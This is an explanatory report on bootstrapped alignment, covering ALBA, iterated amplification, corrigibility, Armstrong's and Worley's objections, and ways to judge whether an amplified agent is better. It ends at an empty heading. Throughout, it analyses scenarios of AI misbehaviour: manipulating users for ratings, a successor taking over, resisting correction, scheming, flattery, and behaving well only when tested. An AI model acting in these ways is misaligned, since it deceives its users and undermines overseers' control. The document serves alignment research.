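# Bootstrapped alignment: can an agent built from an aligned agent serve its user better?

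## The question and where it comes from

Bootstrapped alignment is the attempt to use an AI system that already does what its user wants to produce a more capable system that does so too. It responds to a difficulty in supervising AI. A person can judge a short program or a page of summary, and developers can train a model on such judgments, but some larger tasks are too much for a person to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the examples of setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. It calls such tasks "beyond human scale", meaning that no single person can do them or take in enough of the material to judge how well a machine did them. Code may also become too hard to judge. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) raises the prospect of models that write millions of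 lines too complicated for people to parse.

Investigators at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into a version of this in 2026, when they looked into a hack by AI agents that OpenAI had been testing. The agents left behind about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The small team spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help read them. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how the investigators then wondered whether their AI's account of what the other AI had done was truthful.

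Neither of the two most familiar ways of training a model removes the difficulty. A model that imitates people is fairly safe because it stays close to known human behaviour, but it also stays close to human ability. A model rewarded for results can go well past human ability, but somebody has to choose which results to reward, and easily measured results are only stand-ins for what the user wants. Christiano and his co-authors give the example of a model that maximises reported user satisfaction, which may learn to manipulate people into giving high ratings.

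Bootstrapping is an attempt to get the ability without the stand-in. It starts with agent A, an AI agent that tries to do what its user wants but is limited in what it can do. Agent B is a system built from A by adding more time, many copies of A, an outside memory and some tools. The approach depends on B making better decisions for the user than A does. If it does, B can judge work that A could not, and can help to train something stronger than A.

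### The 2014 version

Paul Christiano published an early form of the idea in December 2014. He is a computer scientist who later helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training technique that made ChatGPT possible. In 2014 he was studying agents that pick whatever action their overseer would rate most highly. (An overseer is the person or system whose judgments train or check another agent.) These agents work best when their overseer is very clever, so the design needs a source of clever overseers.

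Christiano's answer was that a weak agent can oversee a slightly smarter one if the weak agent thinks for a long time. The slightly smarter agent can then oversee one that is smarter still, and so on until the limit is the technology rather than the overseer. In his illustration, a human called Hugh rates the actions of an AI called Arthur, and may ask Arthur for help in working out a rating. Hugh also oversees the Arthur who is helping him, again with Arthur's help. This regress is endless in principle, but in practice Hugh would rate only a sample of the actions, and a model would learn from the sample to predict his ratings. Arthur is not much help at first, but as training makes him more useful, he and Hugh together become a better overseer than Hugh alone, which improves Arthur's further training.

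### The ALBA loop

In February 2016 Christiano turned the regress into an explicit procedure called ALBA, with a separate agent at every stage. A stands for the fast agents and B for the slow ones, and a superscript gives the round.

The loop begins with a human, B⁰, who uses their judgment to train a first model, A¹. The slides for the talk *Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017) list three forms this judgment might take: demonstrations for the model to imitate, feedback on what the model does, or behaviour from which the model infers the human's goals. The resulting agent is weaker than the human but runs much faster.

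Next, A¹ runs at length and becomes B¹. The inputs are A¹ itself, a great deal of computation, and whatever memory and tools are to hand; in the 2017 slides the human expert stays in the system and works alongside the agent. The output is a slow system whose decisions should be better than A¹'s. B¹ then takes over the job that B⁰ had, and rewards a new model, A², for good decisions. Running A² at length gives B², which trains A³. In symbols:

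B⁰ = the human

Aⁿ⁺¹ = Distill(Bⁿ)

Bⁿ⁺¹ = Amplify(Aⁿ⁺¹)

Amplification turns an agent A into an agent B by using more computation on each decision. Distillation trains a fast model, the successor, to imitate B or to earn B's approval.

Suppose the job is that of a personal assistant. B⁰ is a person who does it well, and A¹ learns to answer emails and arrange meetings much as that person would. A¹ has no new abilities, but it is fast and can run in many copies. The person has one copy find a time for the client's team meeting, another arrange lunch and another balance the client's budget, then combines the results. The person and these copies working together are B¹. A² learns to produce directly what B¹ produced by delegating, and the person can then delegate to copies of A².

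B is slower than A because each of B's decisions requires many of A's. In another of Christiano's examples, A does not know whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. It does know that solubility is measured by how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water, that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt, and that a litre dissolves 2 kilograms of sugar. Somebody who asks A for these three facts can work out that sugar is about six times as soluble. B therefore needs several answers from A to produce one of its own, and must also choose the questions and combine the answers. In the general form of the problem, Christiano lets A take one second and B a whole day, which is enough time for 86,400 runs of A one after another, or many more in parallel.

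A system like that is too expensive to use for everyday decisions, but it can train a cheaper model, because it needs to judge only some of that model's actions. Christiano gave figures he would be happy with. If B costs a thousand times as much to run as the model in training, and judges one in ten thousand of that model's actions, the judging adds 10% to the cost of training. He allowed another 10% for the extra care that safe training takes, for a total of 20%.

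Christiano did not expect anyone to build the loop in exactly this form. A single agent that helps to define its own reward while it trains, much as in the 2014 version, would probably be more practical. But the agent could manipulate the reward, and the manipulated reward could then favour more manipulation. One remedy is to have the overseer consult an older copy of the agent, which in effect brings back the separate stages. The explicit sequence of stages makes it easier to work out whether the scheme is sound.

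The 2017 slides end with unsolved problems, and the rest of this report is about one of them: "Human+agent+time must outperform the agent, while remaining aligned."

### Iterated amplification

AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind presented in 2017, soon provided a working precedent. It contains a neural network that suggests moves. As Christiano explains in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, the program amplifies the network by using it to guide 1,600 steps of search, then plays the move that the search selects. Training distills the search back into the network by teaching it to predict the search's outcome directly. As the network improves, so does the search, which gives the network a better target to learn from.

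The analogy is incomplete because no rule determines whether an assistant has served its user well. AlphaGo Zero always has an outside check on whether its search is improving its play, because the rules of Go determine who has won.

By the spring of 2018 the approach had a second name, "iterated distillation and amplification". A summary dated 16 March on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2018) uses both names for it. In October Christiano began to collect his earlier posts in a sequence, *Iterated Amplification* (2018). That month he, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei also published the paper on tasks beyond human scale, from work all three did while at OpenAI.

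Amplifyᴴ(X) denotes a human expert H working with several copies of a model X. H breaks a question into subquestions, copies of X answer them, and H combines the answers. X then learns to predict the team's answer. At the start X answers at random, so the team is no better than H alone. X first learns to answer simple questions, which lets H handle slightly harder ones, and X then learns to answer those too. Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points. X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples from the expert of how to break up a question and combine the results, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers.

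However, a hand-written algorithm played H in place of a human, and the paper states that the experiments don't show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Christiano and Amodei called the exploration so far preliminary. The method assumes that a human can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy does. According to the paper, even a small gain is enough, since ten agents that together do 10% better than one would still give X something to learn from.

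### Three things called bootstrapping

Christiano stopped using "bootstrapping" for the step from A to B as early as October 2016, because people were using the word in many different ways. They still are, and three of its uses are easy to confuse.

One is amplification alone, without training a new model. This means running A for longer, in more copies and with better tools, and using the decisions of the resulting B. The claim that B's decisions are better than A's is called the Bootstrapping Lemma.

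Another is training a successor on B's judgments, as in the second half of the ALBA loop. The successor might learn only to please B, without picking up what made B's judgments good. The Oversight Lemma is the claim that a good enough overseer can train an aligned successor.

In the most recent use of the idea, current models do the research needed to align their successors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes such a plan in order to criticise it. Copies of Agent N work with human researchers to find ways to align Agent N+1 and to estimate the probability that it is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimated probability is high enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. Agent N contributes training methods, experiments and arguments about what the experiments show, and does not have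 to rate its successor's actions one by one. The plan needs an Agent 0 that is not scheming, and it relies on the hope that each new agent will be only a little more capable than the last. Developers have begun to try parts of it. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which its model Claude Sonnet 5 devised fixes for alignment failures in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8.

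In practice the three overlap. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on an alignment problem, a method for training strong models under weak supervision. Each copy had its own workspace, and all nine shared a forum and a place to store code. Together they were an amplified agent doing alignment research.

Amplification is nonetheless central. If B decides no better than A, a successor gains nothing from B's judgments, and it is hard to see why a large team of copies should be trusted with research that one copy would get wrong. The other two uses affect whether the gain can be repeated. Suppose each round of amplification makes a decision take a thousand times more computation. With no new model in between, a decision takes a million times as much computation as the original agent's after two rounds, and a billion times as much after three. Somebody has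 to turn the slow system into a fast one, or find another way to align a fast one, before the next round is practical.

### Better in what sense, and starting from what

Twelve years later, the people closest to the idea disagree on how far it can go. In August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving spent 90 minutes debating scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) opens with Yudkowsky's view that aligning superhuman systems is more or less beyond current human institutions, and Irving signals strong disagreement. Christiano has become more worried about AI in general. In lectures reproduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he calls the present fixes for misbehaving models "promising but partial".

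Some of the disagreement over B comes from confusing two questions, one of which is what "better" means. B exists because the user cannot check hard decisions unaided, so the user's verdict on those decisions cannot be the whole test. There is also no final score, as there is in Go. Without some other standard, no experiment could refute the claim that B serves the user better than A.

The other is how much alignment A must have at the start. A might need to be aligned only at its own capacity, serving the user as well as an optimally motivated system with the same competence and information would. Or it might need full alignment, meaning goals that stay right for the user in every situation and at every level of competence. Gordon Worley's *Bootstrapped Alignment*, a short post from early 2021, starts from the modest end of that range and proposes using a "weakly" aligned AI to build one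 that is aligned by design. If the argument for B works only when A is fully aligned, the builders must solve the whole alignment problem before they begin.

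## What it means for the starting agent to be aligned, and how much is needed

Christiano based ALBA on the modest end of that range. He calls this being "aligned at capacity c", where c is the agent's competence given its time, computation and knowledge. Such an agent does as well as a well-meaning agent with the same limits would. It can therefore give poor advice and still count as aligned, as long as perfect motives would not have produced better advice.

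People use at least three other standards, and Christiano has moved between them. By 2017 he preferred the word "benign". A benign agent optimises in accordance with the user's preferences and does not acquire new preferences of its own as it becomes more capable. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he said that by alignment he meant "intent alignment", the property that an AI is trying to do what its user wants it to do. Full alignment is much more demanding, since the user of a fully aligned agent could hand over all control and never need to take it back.

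### The wrong fruit

Christiano explains intent alignment with an example that can also be used to test the other standards. An assistant buys apples for a client, believing that the client likes them, but the client prefers oranges.

This assistant is intent aligned because Christiano's definition uses what philosophers would call the *de dicto* reading of trying to do what the client wants, in which "do what the client wants" is the assistant's own description of its goal. The assistant is not trying *de re* to do what the client wants, because the client actually wants oranges and the assistant is not trying to get them.

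The assistant is also aligned at capacity c, because a perfectly motivated assistant with the same mistaken belief would have bought apples too. However, a perfectly motivated assistant would first have weighed how much the choice matters against how annoying it would be to ask. If an assistant of this competence should have seen that asking was worthwhile, this one fell short of alignment at capacity c. The assistant is also benign, because it has no preference that competes with the client's. Full alignment is harder to judge, because it depends on what the assistant would do with far more knowledge and power in very different situations, and one shopping trip is no evidence about that.

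Now imagine an apple enthusiast who wants the client to eat apples whatever the client thinks, and who comes home with the same bag of fruit as the helpful assistant. On this trip the enthusiast serves the client equally well, and so seems to be aligned at capacity c. Christiano later ruled out this case by explaining that he meant an agent with competence c that tries to do what the user wants "for every input", not only for everyday ones. If the input included a note from the client asking for oranges, the helpful assistant would buy them and the enthusiast would not.

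| Standard | Helpful assistant who wrongly believes the client likes apples | Enthusiast who wants the client to eat apples |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned at capacity c | Yes, unless an equally competent assistant would have asked first | No, though it takes a request for oranges to reveal it |
| Benign | Yes | No |
| Intent aligned | Yes | No |
| Fully aligned | Unknown | No |

Amplification gives agent B more time, memory and copies, and so more knowledge than agent A has. More knowledge brings the helpful assistant closer to what the client wants, but it only makes the enthusiast better at supplying apples. There is therefore reason to expect B to serve the user better than A if A resembles the helpful assistant, but not if A resembles the enthusiast.

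The motive-based standards are unclear in some cases. They stop applying at very low capacity, since it means little to say that an assistant who cannot recognise or communicate with the client is or isn't trying to help. It is also unclear how bad an agent's mistakes can get before "trying" is the wrong word. Christiano counts an AI that overlooks a serious moral problem as aligned but mistaken. An AI that secretly plots to kill everyone is not aligned, because it hides the plot knowing that the user would object. Many cases fall between these two, and he has called his definition extremely imprecise.

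One could try to remove the vagueness by asking how much good an AI would do with unlimited computing power. Christiano would call an AI that passes this test "asymptotically" aligned, but he does not think the test helps much. It does not show how the AI behaves with the computing power it actually has. An AI with a crude picture of what people want might do well with unlimited computing power and still cause a great deal of harm with less.

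A more serious complaint is that defining alignment by motives reclassifies some of the hardest alignment problems as problems of competence. An agent that is trying to help may misunderstand what its user values, and Christiano's list of mistakes an aligned agent could make includes building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Bootstrapping can therefore fail when agent A builds the next agent, even if A fully meets the definition.

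### Armstrong's objection

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who works on AI safety, doubts that "aligned at capacity c" is meaningful. In a post also called *ALBA*, he described Christiano's proposal as good in practice but flawed in principle, and illustrated the flaw with a chain of agents.

Let r be a reward function, a rule that scores how good a situation is. Suppose r matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in a few unusual ones that people have thought to consider. For example, r might score how often people laugh and how rarely they complain. In ordinary life, it is hard to raise that score by much without making people happier.

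1. The human, B⁰, trains A¹ with a reward r₁ in order to keep A¹ aligned with B⁰.
2. A¹ gains capacity and becomes B¹, which works out a reward r₂ for A², and so on up the chain.
3. If the humans do not go looking for exotic test cases, the best they can hope for is that the rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on get closer and closer to r.
4. Eventually some agent Aⁿ is powerful enough to overwhelm the whole system and take over. It does so in full agreement with Bⁿ⁻¹, because the two share an objective.
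5. Aⁿ pushes the world into extraordinary circumstances, where r no longer matches happiness, and maximises r there. With the score above, it might drug everybody into constant laughter.

The result is likely to be disastrous for people, even though every agent passed on the goal it received and only the agents' capacity changed. Armstrong asks when the agents became misaligned and finds that several answers make sense. The misalignment could have begun with Aⁿ, the agent that did the damage, with A¹, which already had the faulty goal, or even with the human who started the chain. If the same goal is aligned in a weak agent and misaligned in a strong one, it is hard to see what it means to keep an agent aligned while its capacity grows.

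In a reply in the comments, Christiano accepted that it was reasonable to question his abstractions, and that they might well be where his whole approach fails. However, he thought the objection fails if "aligned at capacity c" means "trying its best to do what we want". Suppose agent N has to choose the values of agent N+1, and picks r. If humans can clearly see that maximising r is against their interests, compared with leaving them in meaningful control, then agent N has not tried to do what they want. On this view, the chain went wrong when an agent first gave its successor r as a fixed goal.

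This is a good answer to the example as Armstrong stated it. All of his agents resemble the apple enthusiast in that they pursue r for its own sake, and r happens to suit people for a while. An agent that pursues a fixed measure does need something like full alignment, because the measure has to be right in every circumstance that any later agent can bring about. An agent that is motivated to find out what the user wants, and then do it, can start with a very incomplete picture and improve it. But the answer depends on the harm being clear to people.

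One commenter expected that r would usually conflict with human interests in ways that nobody notices until the consequences arrive. People would then object, and the agent would switch to the nearest plan that their objection does not rule out. The commenter thought that keeping a person in the loop gives only superficial protection, because the agent may change what that person values, by accident or on purpose. Even an AI that sincerely looks for ways to improve people's lives could come up with entertainment that they cannot put down, or with moral arguments that are very persuasive but wrong.

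Armstrong thought the core problem was establishing what humans really want in all circumstances, including exotic ones, given how easy humans are to "hack". He asked whether this was any easier than assuming that the first AI has the right goals. Christiano answered that he did not know what Armstrong really wanted even in mundane circumstances, but could still try his best to help Armstrong get it, even if Armstrong were an alien with a completely different kind of mind. He believed this kind of motive would be enough to avert catastrophe.

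The two came closest to agreeing when they discussed machine learning. Christiano cited ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as a weak system that is basically trying to do what he wants. He added that such a system may generalise catastrophically to situations it has not seen. Armstrong replied that this probably summarised his whole objection.

Christiano, though, considered this a separate problem. A model can generalise badly even if its developers train it on the correct reward, and a model that could reliably maximise any reward would not have the problem. He therefore wanted to treat it as a matter of making machine learning reliable, and to set it aside while working on rewards. Armstrong disagreed. He wrote that ALBA is more complicated than it needs to be if nothing is wrong with the reward, but that a procedure like ALBA might help to fix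 a faulty one, which is why he liked the proposal in practice.

Another commenter thought that Armstrong had misdescribed ALBA in two ways. First, B is supposed to consider more consequences than the human can and to reflect more, so its feedback should extend increasingly far beyond ordinary circumstances instead of settling at r. Second, ALBA trains each agent to earn only its next reward, not its total future reward. Any foresight in the agent's behaviour has to come from the overseer's feedback, so in situations the overseer can't judge well, the agent should be incompetent rather than dangerously effective. The second point is less reassuring now, because developers train current agents on the results of long tasks, and those agents do a lot of their own planning.

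Armstrong answered that extending the feedback to new circumstances was roughly how he would run ALBA in practice. The commenter did not see the difference, since ALBA is supposed to do the same thing in theory. The exchange ended with Armstrong repeating that the theory depended on the idea of being "aligned at a certain capacity", which he said made little sense.

By then the disagreement was mostly about how to classify the problem. Both men accepted that a trained model might stop serving its user in unfamiliar situations. Armstrong took this as evidence against the concept of alignment at a capacity, and Christiano took it as a reason to work on reliability. Anyone building B has to deal with it either way. Amplification puts A in unfamiliar situations, such as working on a fragment of a much larger problem without the context, and B is useless if A stops trying to help in them. So A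 has to keep trying to help on every input B will give it, which is much more than behaving well in everyday use but less than full alignment.

### Worley's argument that weak alignment is only a tool

Gordon Worley's *Bootstrapped Alignment* is more pessimistic about partial alignment. Worley argues that any AI aligned by optimisation will eventually go wrong, and that such an AI is useful, at best, for building a different kind of AI that won't go wrong.

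The opening premise is that optimisation unavoidably leads to "Goodharting", named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. For example, schools that care only about exam results may neglect whatever the exams leave out. Worley thinks this is unavoidable because every choice relies on an observation, which can differ from what the chooser cares about.

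Worley also assumes that builders can slow this process but not stop it. They might have the AI choose at random from the best few per cent of its options instead of always taking the top one (quantilisation), or settle for any option that is good enough (satisficing). In either case, Worley expects that enough optimisation pressure will eventually break the link between the measure and the goal.

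It follows that no method that works by optimising for alignment can produce an AI that stays aligned. Worley applies this to several well-known proposals, including HCH, an idealised tree of people who answer questions by consulting copies of the same tree; debate, in which AIs argue in front of a judge; and methods that infer a person's goals from their behaviour.

That leaves three options. One is not to build AI, which Worley considers unrealistic unless industrial civilisation collapses. Another is to build "Friendly AI", Worley's term for an AI designed from the start to be aligned, perhaps with a mathematical proof, but nobody seems to be making progress on that. The third is to align an AI by optimisation, keep it too weak to cause an existential catastrophe, and use it to build Friendly AI. Worley does not like this plan but sees no realistic alternative in a race against less careful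 developers.

Rohin Shah summarised the post in his March 2021 newsletter issue *Theoretical models that predict scaling laws*. In his summary, a bootstrapped system may be imperfectly aligned but is "aligned enough" to help people build perfectly aligned ones. Worley does not explain how much alignment is enough, but the post warns that a method might overshoot and produce an AI too capable for its weak alignment, and that people probably would not realise this had happened.

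In the comments under the post, one reader questioned the opening premise by asking how close an agent has to get to the maximum of some function, and how quickly, before it counts as optimising that function. Worley answered very broadly that optimising is choosing one thing over another to try to make the world look one way and not another, and that it basically requires only a signal and a feedback loop. A thermostat has both. It switches the heating on and off according to a reading that can differ from the temperature in the rest of the room, but the error stays small because a thermostat cannot do much to exploit it. If the premise covers every feedback loop, it does not follow that the damage will be serious. The damage depends on how hard the system optimises and how far the measure is from the goal.

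The same reader pointed out that the premise also counts against Friendly AI. By Worley's reasoning, it seems impossible to build an AI with exactly the right goals from the start, and an AI that people keep correcting relies on corrections that are themselves a form of optimisation. Worley replied that the AI would have to be an optimiser to do anything useful, but that the process of designing it would not be one. He then conceded that choosing the criteria for a Friendly AI is still technically optimisation, though constrained as far as possible. If careful constraint is good enough for Friendly AI, it is not obvious why it could never be good enough for HCH or debate.

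The reader also doubted that anyone could align an AI without feedback, because the world is probably chaotic. Small differences at the start would grow into large ones, so the builders would have to get the AI's initial state exactly right. Worley was also pessimistic, noting that after 20 years people still did not know how to begin.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* studies the premise mathematically, using Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states and actions. In many of these worlds, training an agent on an imperfect reward quite often led to Goodharting. The researchers explained the effect geometrically and used this to design a rule for when to stop training that provably avoids it. The rule is pessimistic, so it usually gives up some reward that the agent could safely have earned. These worlds are much simpler than the one in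 which an AI assistant works, but the result is enough to refute the claim that builders can only delay the problem, since builders in these worlds can avoid it by stopping early.

A weaker version of the premise still holds. Any measure will fail if an agent optimises it harder than its accuracy allows. This constrains bootstrapping but does not rule it out, because the measure can improve. In experiments with language models, larger reward models (models that score another model's answers) have shown a smaller gap between the score and true quality after the same training. If B is a better judge than A, then an agent should likewise be able to optimise B's judgments harder than A's before they fail. The scheme would then be safe as long as the overseer improves at least as quickly as the agents it trains.

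Nobody knows in advance whether bootstrapping will work. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* gives this as the main reason for rejecting AI companies' plans. It argues that a company that intends to have AI solve alignment has admitted that it cannot solve the problem itself, so the company is proposing to solve a problem of unknown difficulty with a technique nobody has used before. This is a strong reason not to stake everything on the plan. It has less bearing on whether B would do better than A, since it does not depend on any particular way bootstrapping might fail.

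### Agents that help to correct themselves

Christiano's own case for partial alignment relies on corrigibility rather than on keeping optimisation weak. In *Corrigibility*, a June 2017 post, he says he wants AI systems that help him find out whether he has built the right AI, correct his mistakes, stay informed and in effective control, and ensure that his AI systems continue to do all of this. He calls such an agent corrigible. Other people often use the word more narrowly, for an agent that does not resist being switched off.

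Christiano would say that an agent can be aligned without being corrigible. Suppose somebody gives an AI an indirect definition of their long-term values, and the AI pursues those values effectively. It might well take power away from that person for a while, because it could then expand faster.

Christiano first argues that corrigibility comes fairly easily to a benign agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, because the overseer prefers it to be corrigible. The agent turns off when the overseer presses the off switch because the overseer wants it to, without needing a special mechanism or a delicate balance of incentives. It also doesn't need to understand the overseer very well, since even a crude model of a person is enough to predict that they do not want to hear lies. Christiano also thinks it is easier to judge whether a plan would mislead somebody than to come up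 with the misleading plan, so agents should get better at avoiding deception as they get smarter.

An agent that accepts correction only as a means to a further goal is much more fragile. It may let the overseer correct it because it believes they share long-term values. If those values differ even slightly, the agent and the overseer become adversaries, and the agent has a reason to resist correction.

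The most important claim for bootstrapping is that a corrigible agent's errors tend to shrink. Most agents would rather build successors that share their own preferences, so if an agent has a distorted version of the overseer's preferences, its successors will probably inherit the distortion or make it worse. A corrigible agent would rather build successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it does not yet know exactly what those are, it knows that the overseer would want its approximation to improve. Agents that start with somewhat different errors should therefore all move towards the same place, which Christiano calls a "broad basin of attraction". He compares the succession of agents to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, whereas those who expect any false move to be fatal imagine them on a balance beam.

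Christiano applies this to amplification too. B's values may drift away from A's as B grows more powerful, but B will keep trying to correct the drift unless it is large enough to destroy B's corrigibility. He concluded that in his earlier posts he should have argued for agents that stay corrigible rather than benign.

A little arithmetic helps to show what the claim requires. Let eₙ be the size of the gap between what agent n takes the user to want and what the user does want. Suppose that each new agent inherits a fraction k of the old gap and adds a fresh error d of its own:

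eₙ₊₁ = k·eₙ + d

If each agent corrects half of the gap it inherits, then k is 0.5. With d = 1 and a starting gap of 4, the gap falls to 3, 2.5, and 2.25, and eventually settles at 2. It never reaches zero, because each agent adds a new gap of d. If each agent instead makes the inherited gap 10% worse, then k is 1.1, and the gap grows from 4 to 5.4, 6.9, and 8.6, and keeps growing. Christiano in effect argues that k is less than 1 for corrigible agents, and that d is too small to stop them from being corrigible.

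He called the argument a simplification and "not at all formal", and he accepted that some small changes to a mind would make it fall off the beam. He also set aside the question of whether a model that has learned to predict its overseer's wishes will still predict them correctly on unfamiliar inputs. Learning to be corrigible does not protect an agent from that kind of failure, which is the one Armstrong had in mind.

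### How the errors could grow instead

An agent can correct only the errors that somebody detects, and developers have no way to measure corrigibility. They can see what an agent does much more easily than why it does it. If each generation removes only the flaws that show, the remaining flaws will be the ones that are hard to detect. For example, an agent with a slight tendency to tell its overseer what they want to hear will also tend to give a reassuring report about that tendency. In the arithmetic above, k may be well below 1 for ordinary misunderstandings and above 1 for flaws of this kind.

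Manipulation is especially hard to detect. If an AI could convince anybody of anything in a pleasant hour of conversation, it would be impossible to list all the ways it could get round the user's control, because an enjoyable chat would be one of them. Christiano answers that the user can object to the AI's purpose even if the method is pleasant. If the user asked the AI what it was trying to achieve and it replied that it wanted him to believe a certain thing, he would tell it that it had misunderstood him, and it would try again. This depends on the AI answering truthfully, so it protects people from an AI that has misunderstood them but not from one that has begun to deceive them.

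An agent could also reason its way out of being corrigible while meaning well. An assistant devoted to its user might come to care about the user's friends too, and decide that it will always obey the user unless the user tries to harm one of them. The exception may never apply, but the assistant now has a goal that it will defend against its user, and it believes it has become a better assistant. Nobody has observed this happening, and the story assumes that the agent thinks rather like a person. The same is true of the story in which a corrigible agent notices its flaws and asks for help with them.

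Yudkowsky worries that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then reconsider the principle behind its behaviour once it is smarter and start to act in extreme or unforeseen ways. So he would not rely on corrigibility unless it were simple enough for people to formalise and check. Christiano instead expects corrigibility to shape how the agent reasons, not to be a rule that the agent looks up and reinterprets. He gave about even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance.

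The best reason to expect errors to grow is that a chain does not recover on its own once an agent stops being corrigible. Such an agent has a reason to protect its goals and pass them on, whereas a corrigible agent with a small flaw may lose the flaw or keep it, depending on how well correction works. Even a low risk therefore accumulates. If 2% of generations lose corrigibility, about a third of all chains will have lost it by the twentieth generation. People outside the chain might still notice and intervene, but bootstrapping is meant for work that people cannot judge unaided.

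How aligned A needs to be therefore depends on the kind of flaw it has. If A is wrong about its user's tastes or knows little about the world, it can be far from fully aligned and still be a sound starting point, because it would welcome the correction that B's extra time and knowledge make possible. A small flaw in A's honesty or in its willingness to accept correction is much more dangerous, because B's extra time and knowledge would make that flaw harder to find.

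## What it means for one agent's decisions to be better than another's

When we claim that B serves its user better than A, we are comparing their policies, the rules that map what each agent observes to what it does. In *Capability amplification* (2019), Christiano counts one policy as at least as good as another if people are at least as happy with it "in any situation that we think might arise in practice". B is therefore better than A if people would prefer B in at least one realistic situation and would not prefer A in any.

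Christiano compares policies because he thinks writing down exactly what people want from an AI would be a massive project. People can prefer one of two agents without doing that. The drawback is that in many pairs of agents, neither is better than the other.

Suppose A is a personal assistant, and a client scores A and B out of ten on two jobs:

| Job | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a two-week trip | 5 | 8 |
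| Answering a message that needs a reply within a minute | 5 | 3 |

Neither agent is at least as good as the other, B because of the message and A because of the trip. Mathematicians call an ordering partial if it leaves some pairs unranked, and Rohin Shah pointed out in a comment that Christiano's looks partial. In a partial order, "no worse than" is a weaker condition than "at least as good as". Here B is no worse than A, because A is not better than B, but B is still not at least as good as A. Shah thought one of Christiano's definitions used the weaker condition where it needed the stronger.

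So evidence that B is not better than A is not necessarily evidence that B is worse. In this example, B's builders could also close the gap by having B pass urgent messages straight to one of the copies of A it contains and send the reply. An amplified agent that can always fall back on A's answer does worse than A only when it fails to notice that A's answer is better.

### Four readings of "better"

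Taken literally, Christiano's ordering is very strict. B is not better if it gives a single bad reply, even if it does far better at everything else. Testers cannot confirm that B is better, because there are too many situations to try, though one counterexample is enough to refute it. A mathematician might prove it for a narrow task such as sorting a list, but nobody knows how to prove that a travel plan suits a client. This literal reading can also be too lenient, because it covers only the situations that people think might arise. A powerful agent can bring about other situations, as the last agent in Armstrong's chain did.

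A commenter called Hoagy suggested comparing the two agents' average performance over the situations people expect, and added that this is a much weaker requirement. Averages can always be compared. In the table, B gains 3 points on each trip and loses 2 on each urgent message, so B has the higher average if trips make up more than 40% of the jobs. Developers can check a claim about averages by having somebody score the results of a random sample of real jobs. But the finding holds only for that mix of jobs, which is likely to change because a client who sees that B is good at hard jobs will give it more of them. The sample may also contain none of the rare cases that matter most.

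A cautious user might prefer to compare the worst that each agent would do, in which case A wins by 5 to 3. Testers who search for inputs that make an agent fail are best placed to check this, but they learn only the worst failure they found. Worst cases are also a poor guide when they are very unlikely. By this measure, an assistant that turns down every job would beat one that does thousands of jobs well and once books a disastrous flight.

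All three readings need a score for each decision. The user's immediate approval is the easiest score to collect. Another option is the user's considered judgment, which is the score she would give after seeing the consequences, hearing criticism and thinking it over. The two can differ a lot. If B tells a client that she can't afford the house she loves, she may be annoyed that evening and grateful two years later. An agent that flatters her would get her approval at first and lose it later.

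The client's considered judgment is closest to what people mean by serving somebody well, but it is also the hardest to observe. Only she can supply it, she may need years to reach it, and for some decisions she will never find out what the alternative would have led to. It can also mislead, because if B provides the facts and arguments she reflects on, B can influence her judgment of it. Somebody independent of B should therefore supply at least some of the criticism.

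To make "B is better than A" testable, a developer has to settle all of this in advance. For example, the developer might predict that clients who have seen the results and heard an independent critic will score B's decisions higher on average than A's on a random sample of last year's jobs. The developer might also predict that a team of testers given a month will not get B to do serious harm. These predictions could turn out false, and they are much narrower than the claim that B is better in every situation.

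### Winning almost every comparison

B can do better than A nearly every time and still be a bad choice. Let each of A's decisions be worth 1 unit to the user. Each of B's is worth 1.2 units, except that one decision in 10,000 goes badly wrong and costs the user 5,000. B wins 9,999 of every 10,000 comparisons, but the average value of its decisions is lower than A's:

0.9999 × 1.2 − 0.0001 × 5,000 ≈ 0.70

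Over 10,000 decisions the user can expect 10,000 units from A and about 7,000 from B. To find the risk p at which the two agents break even, set B's average equal to A's:

(1 − p) × 1.2 − 5,000 × p = 1

p = 0.2 ÷ 5,001.2 ≈ 0.00004

That is 1 in 25,000. With a smaller risk B is better on average, and with a larger one A is.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to show whether B's risk of disaster is above or below the line. A trial of 1,000 decisions has a 90% chance of including no disaster, in which case B looks 20% better than A. Even a trial of 10,000 decisions has a 37% chance of including none. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 25,000, testers need about 75,000 consecutive decisions without a disaster. If B takes a day over each decision, that is about 205 years of running time, though testers could run many copies of B in parallel.

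These figures assume that disasters happen at random and that B behaves the same in tests as in use. If a particular kind of request triggers a disaster, anyone who discovers it can cause one at will. And if B has motives of its own and behaves well whenever it might be under test, even 75,000 test decisions without a disaster put no limit on the risk.

A user who looks only at worst cases will reject B even if the risk of disaster is one in a trillion, which seems too strict. An average can be too lenient, because it treats the 5,000 units as a loss the user can earn back. At the break-even risk, 25,000 decisions have a 63% chance of including at least one disaster. That may be acceptable if the user can recover from the disaster, but not if it bankrupts the user or leaves nobody able to correct B.

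### Beating A and still falling short

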